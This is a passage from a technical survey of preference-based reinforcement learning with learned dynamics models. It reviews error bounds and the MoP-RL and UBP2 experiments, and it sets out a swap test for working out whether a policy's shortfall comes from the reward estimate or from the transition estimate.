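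*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) bounds the error in the learned reward. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of labels grows. Another depends on the accuracy of the transition and observation models, and more labels don't reduce it. A further term comes from a stabilising step in the fit.

They also give a condition under which belief errors don't keep growing over time. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_O the smallest overlap between the observation distributions in any two states. If α = (1−κ_P)(4−3κ_O) is below 1, the accumulated belief error is at most 1/(1−α) times the bound on the error added at each step. For example, if κ_P is 0.8 and κ_O is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the factor is 2. In the warehouse, the same push from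 two distant cells leads to entirely different places, so κ_P is 0 and the condition isn't met.

Timor and colleagues study a policy-gradient method, which estimates from sampled trajectories how small changes to the policy would affect its value. They show that imagining more trajectories doesn't correct a reward network's consistent mistakes, just as collecting more ratings doesn't correct a consistent mistake by the raters. More trajectories reduce only the noise from independent errors that average to zero. A fixed reward network makes the same mistake each time it scores the same state, so most of its errors remain.

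For independent noise, they also compare buying a few careful ratings with buying many rough ones. If the variance is inversely proportional to the money spent on each trajectory, as when we average the ratings of several independent raters, both choices add the same amount of noise. If the variance falls faster than that, careful ratings are better.

### Two experiments with both parts learned

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested preference learning with a learned transition model in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Their method, MoP-RL, first trains the transition network on data gathered by exploring without a reward. It then plans with this network, collects preferences between the resulting imagined trajectories, and updates the reward. The baseline was PEBBLE, a model-free method given the same number of labels. A program generated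 the labels from the true reward, without mistakes.

| Task and labels | Method | Exploration episodes | Training episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze from images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
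| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions than PEBBLE, but in the first maze this is true only if exploration is excluded. With exploration included, MoP-RL used 1,030 episodes and PEBBLE used 350. The transition network helps if several people want different behaviour on the same floor, since each new person requires only another 30 episodes. If PEBBLE can also reuse its exploration, both methods need 1,150 episodes for five people. In the image maze, MoP-RL used fewer episodes for both exploration and training, and ten imperfect demonstrations raised its success rate to 69%. The evidence is limited because each maze result is based on only 16 test episodes, and those for the robot arm on four.

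*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts without a pretrained model or earlier data. The learner trains ensembles for the reward, the transitions and the value function while it acts. It plans 7 or 11 steps ahead and adds a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three. When requesting labels, it gives priority to trajectory pairs whose predicted preference is high or uncertain. When the labels run out, a policy network replaces the planner.

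The researchers used ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 1 million steps per task. A program again supplied the labels, from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. UBP2's average success rate was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE, two model-free methods. These figures are averages over the whole training run, so they reflect how fast each method learned as well as how good its final policy was. Hammering remained hard for UBP2, which had a success rate of 29.9% on that task.

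Removing parts of the method, with five runs per task, gave a rough idea of which uncertainties matter:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for transition uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without the optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

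The transition bonus made about ten times as much difference as the reward bonus, possibly because the choice of pairs already accounts for reward uncertainty. Results for individual tasks varied widely, and performance on the door-opening task was better without the reward bonus.

The regret bound for UBP2 also has separate terms for the two models. Over N episodes it is of order

H³·√N·(Γ_d^1.5 + Γ_r^1.5),

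plus the accumulated error of the value function. Γ_d and Γ_r measure how much the data can still reveal about the transitions and the reward. The proof assumes Gaussian processes, a statistical model with well-calibrated uncertainty, in place of neural ensembles. It doesn't trace the error that comes from learning the reward through comparisons, so it can't tell a designer how many labels to buy. It can also be very weak. For a common class of moderately smooth functions (Matérn functions with smoothness 5/2), their growth rates make the bound smaller than order N only if the state and action together have at most two dimensions.

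Nabail and colleagues also tried turning the bonuses into penalties when testing the trained system. The success rate fell from 86% to 51% at pressing a coffee machine's button and from 78% to 31% at opening a drawer. In Pace and colleagues' small test problem, by contrast, performance dropped without pessimism. Pace and colleagues' learner had only logged data, while UBP2 had already explored the states it needed. Nabail and colleagues suspect that disagreement between their networks is a useful guide for exploration but a poor measure of risk.

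Learning the transitions doesn't always help. When the input was camera images instead of joint positions and similar readings, a model-free method beat UBP2 at making a simulated cheetah run.

### The swap test

When a policy does worse in reality than in the model, we can't tell from the failure alone which estimate caused it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse the same ranking in the real environment. The swap test replaces one estimate at a time with the truth:

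1. Train a policy with r̂ and P̂, and measure its real value, meaning its value under the true reward and transitions.
2. Replace r̂ with the true reward, keep P̂, train a new policy from scratch and measure its real value.
3. Replace P̂ with the true simulator, keep r̂, and do the same.
4. Replace both. This gives the best result that the planner can achieve, and any remaining shortfall comes from planning or training.

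Each version should have the same training budget and several runs, because a difference between single runs may be chance.

| What restores the performance | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Only the true reward | The reward estimate |
| Only the true simulator | The transition estimate |
| Either one | The combination; improve whichever is cheaper |
| Only both together | Both estimates |
| Not even both | The planner or the policy training |

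The earlier example with two pushes is a case of the third row. The learner picked push B and lost 72.6. Push A looks better with the true reward and the estimated transitions, at 66.9 to 60.5, and also with the estimated reward and the true transitions, at 95 to 30.8. Replacing either estimate with the true value therefore recovers the entire loss, so the loss can't be meaningfully divided between the two estimates.

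Pace and colleagues report half of this test by comparing the value of a policy trained with the true reward and the learned transitions to the value of the best policy. The difference is the loss in value due to error in the learned transitions, and further labels can reduce only the rest of the loss. The comparisons for MoP-RL and UBP2 are between complete methods, so they don't show which estimate limits the result.

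The test can mislead if the learner used P̂ to infer the reward from demonstrations, because the errors in P̂ and in the inferred reward may cancel. Step 3 must then include re-inferring the reward with the true transitions. The same applies to rewards inferred from preferences if the learner needed P̂ to form its beliefs.

### When neither swap is possible

A warehouse may have no exact simulator, and people may be unable to write down the true reward. We can still separate errors in the transition model from errors in the reward estimate r̂ by running a few real episodes. Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 8 for the chosen policy. We run the policy for 100 episodes and score the recordings with r̂, and the average is 7.6. Both figures use r̂, so the difference of 0.4 comes from the transition model or from chance (the standard error can be as high as 0.5). If people then score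 the same recordings and the average is 5, the other 2.6 comes from the reward estimate. If people can only compare recordings, we can check how often r̂ predicts their choices.

This explains why the chosen policy performs worse than expected, but the learner may also have rejected a better policy because it underestimated that policy's value. We should therefore also run a second policy, such as the best one under another plausible reward or transition model.

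If the test shows that the policy exploits errors in P̂, the recordings from those episodes are useful new transition data. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses people's preferences to repair the transition model.

We can test the models without collecting new episodes by setting aside part of the log before fitting them. Starting from recorded states in that part, we use P̂ to predict the outcomes of the recorded pushes and compare, for example, the predicted and actual shares of episodes that reach the charger. Comparing single trajectories would be unfair because even the true model can't predict which way the cart will slip. We check r̂ against reward labels that we left out of the fit. Both checks cover only the places in the log, and the new policy may go elsewhere.

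We can also test which estimate the choice of policy depends on by refitting P̂ with half the transition data while keeping r̂ fixed, then refitting r̂ with half the labels while keeping the original P̂ fixed. If only the first refit changes the policy, more transition data will probably help more than more labels. This test doesn't reveal errors that every fit shares, such as a predicted position inside a pillar or a bias common to all raters. If the checks disagree or the log hardly covers the new policy's route, a policy closer to the logged one is safer, because the logged policy's results are already known.
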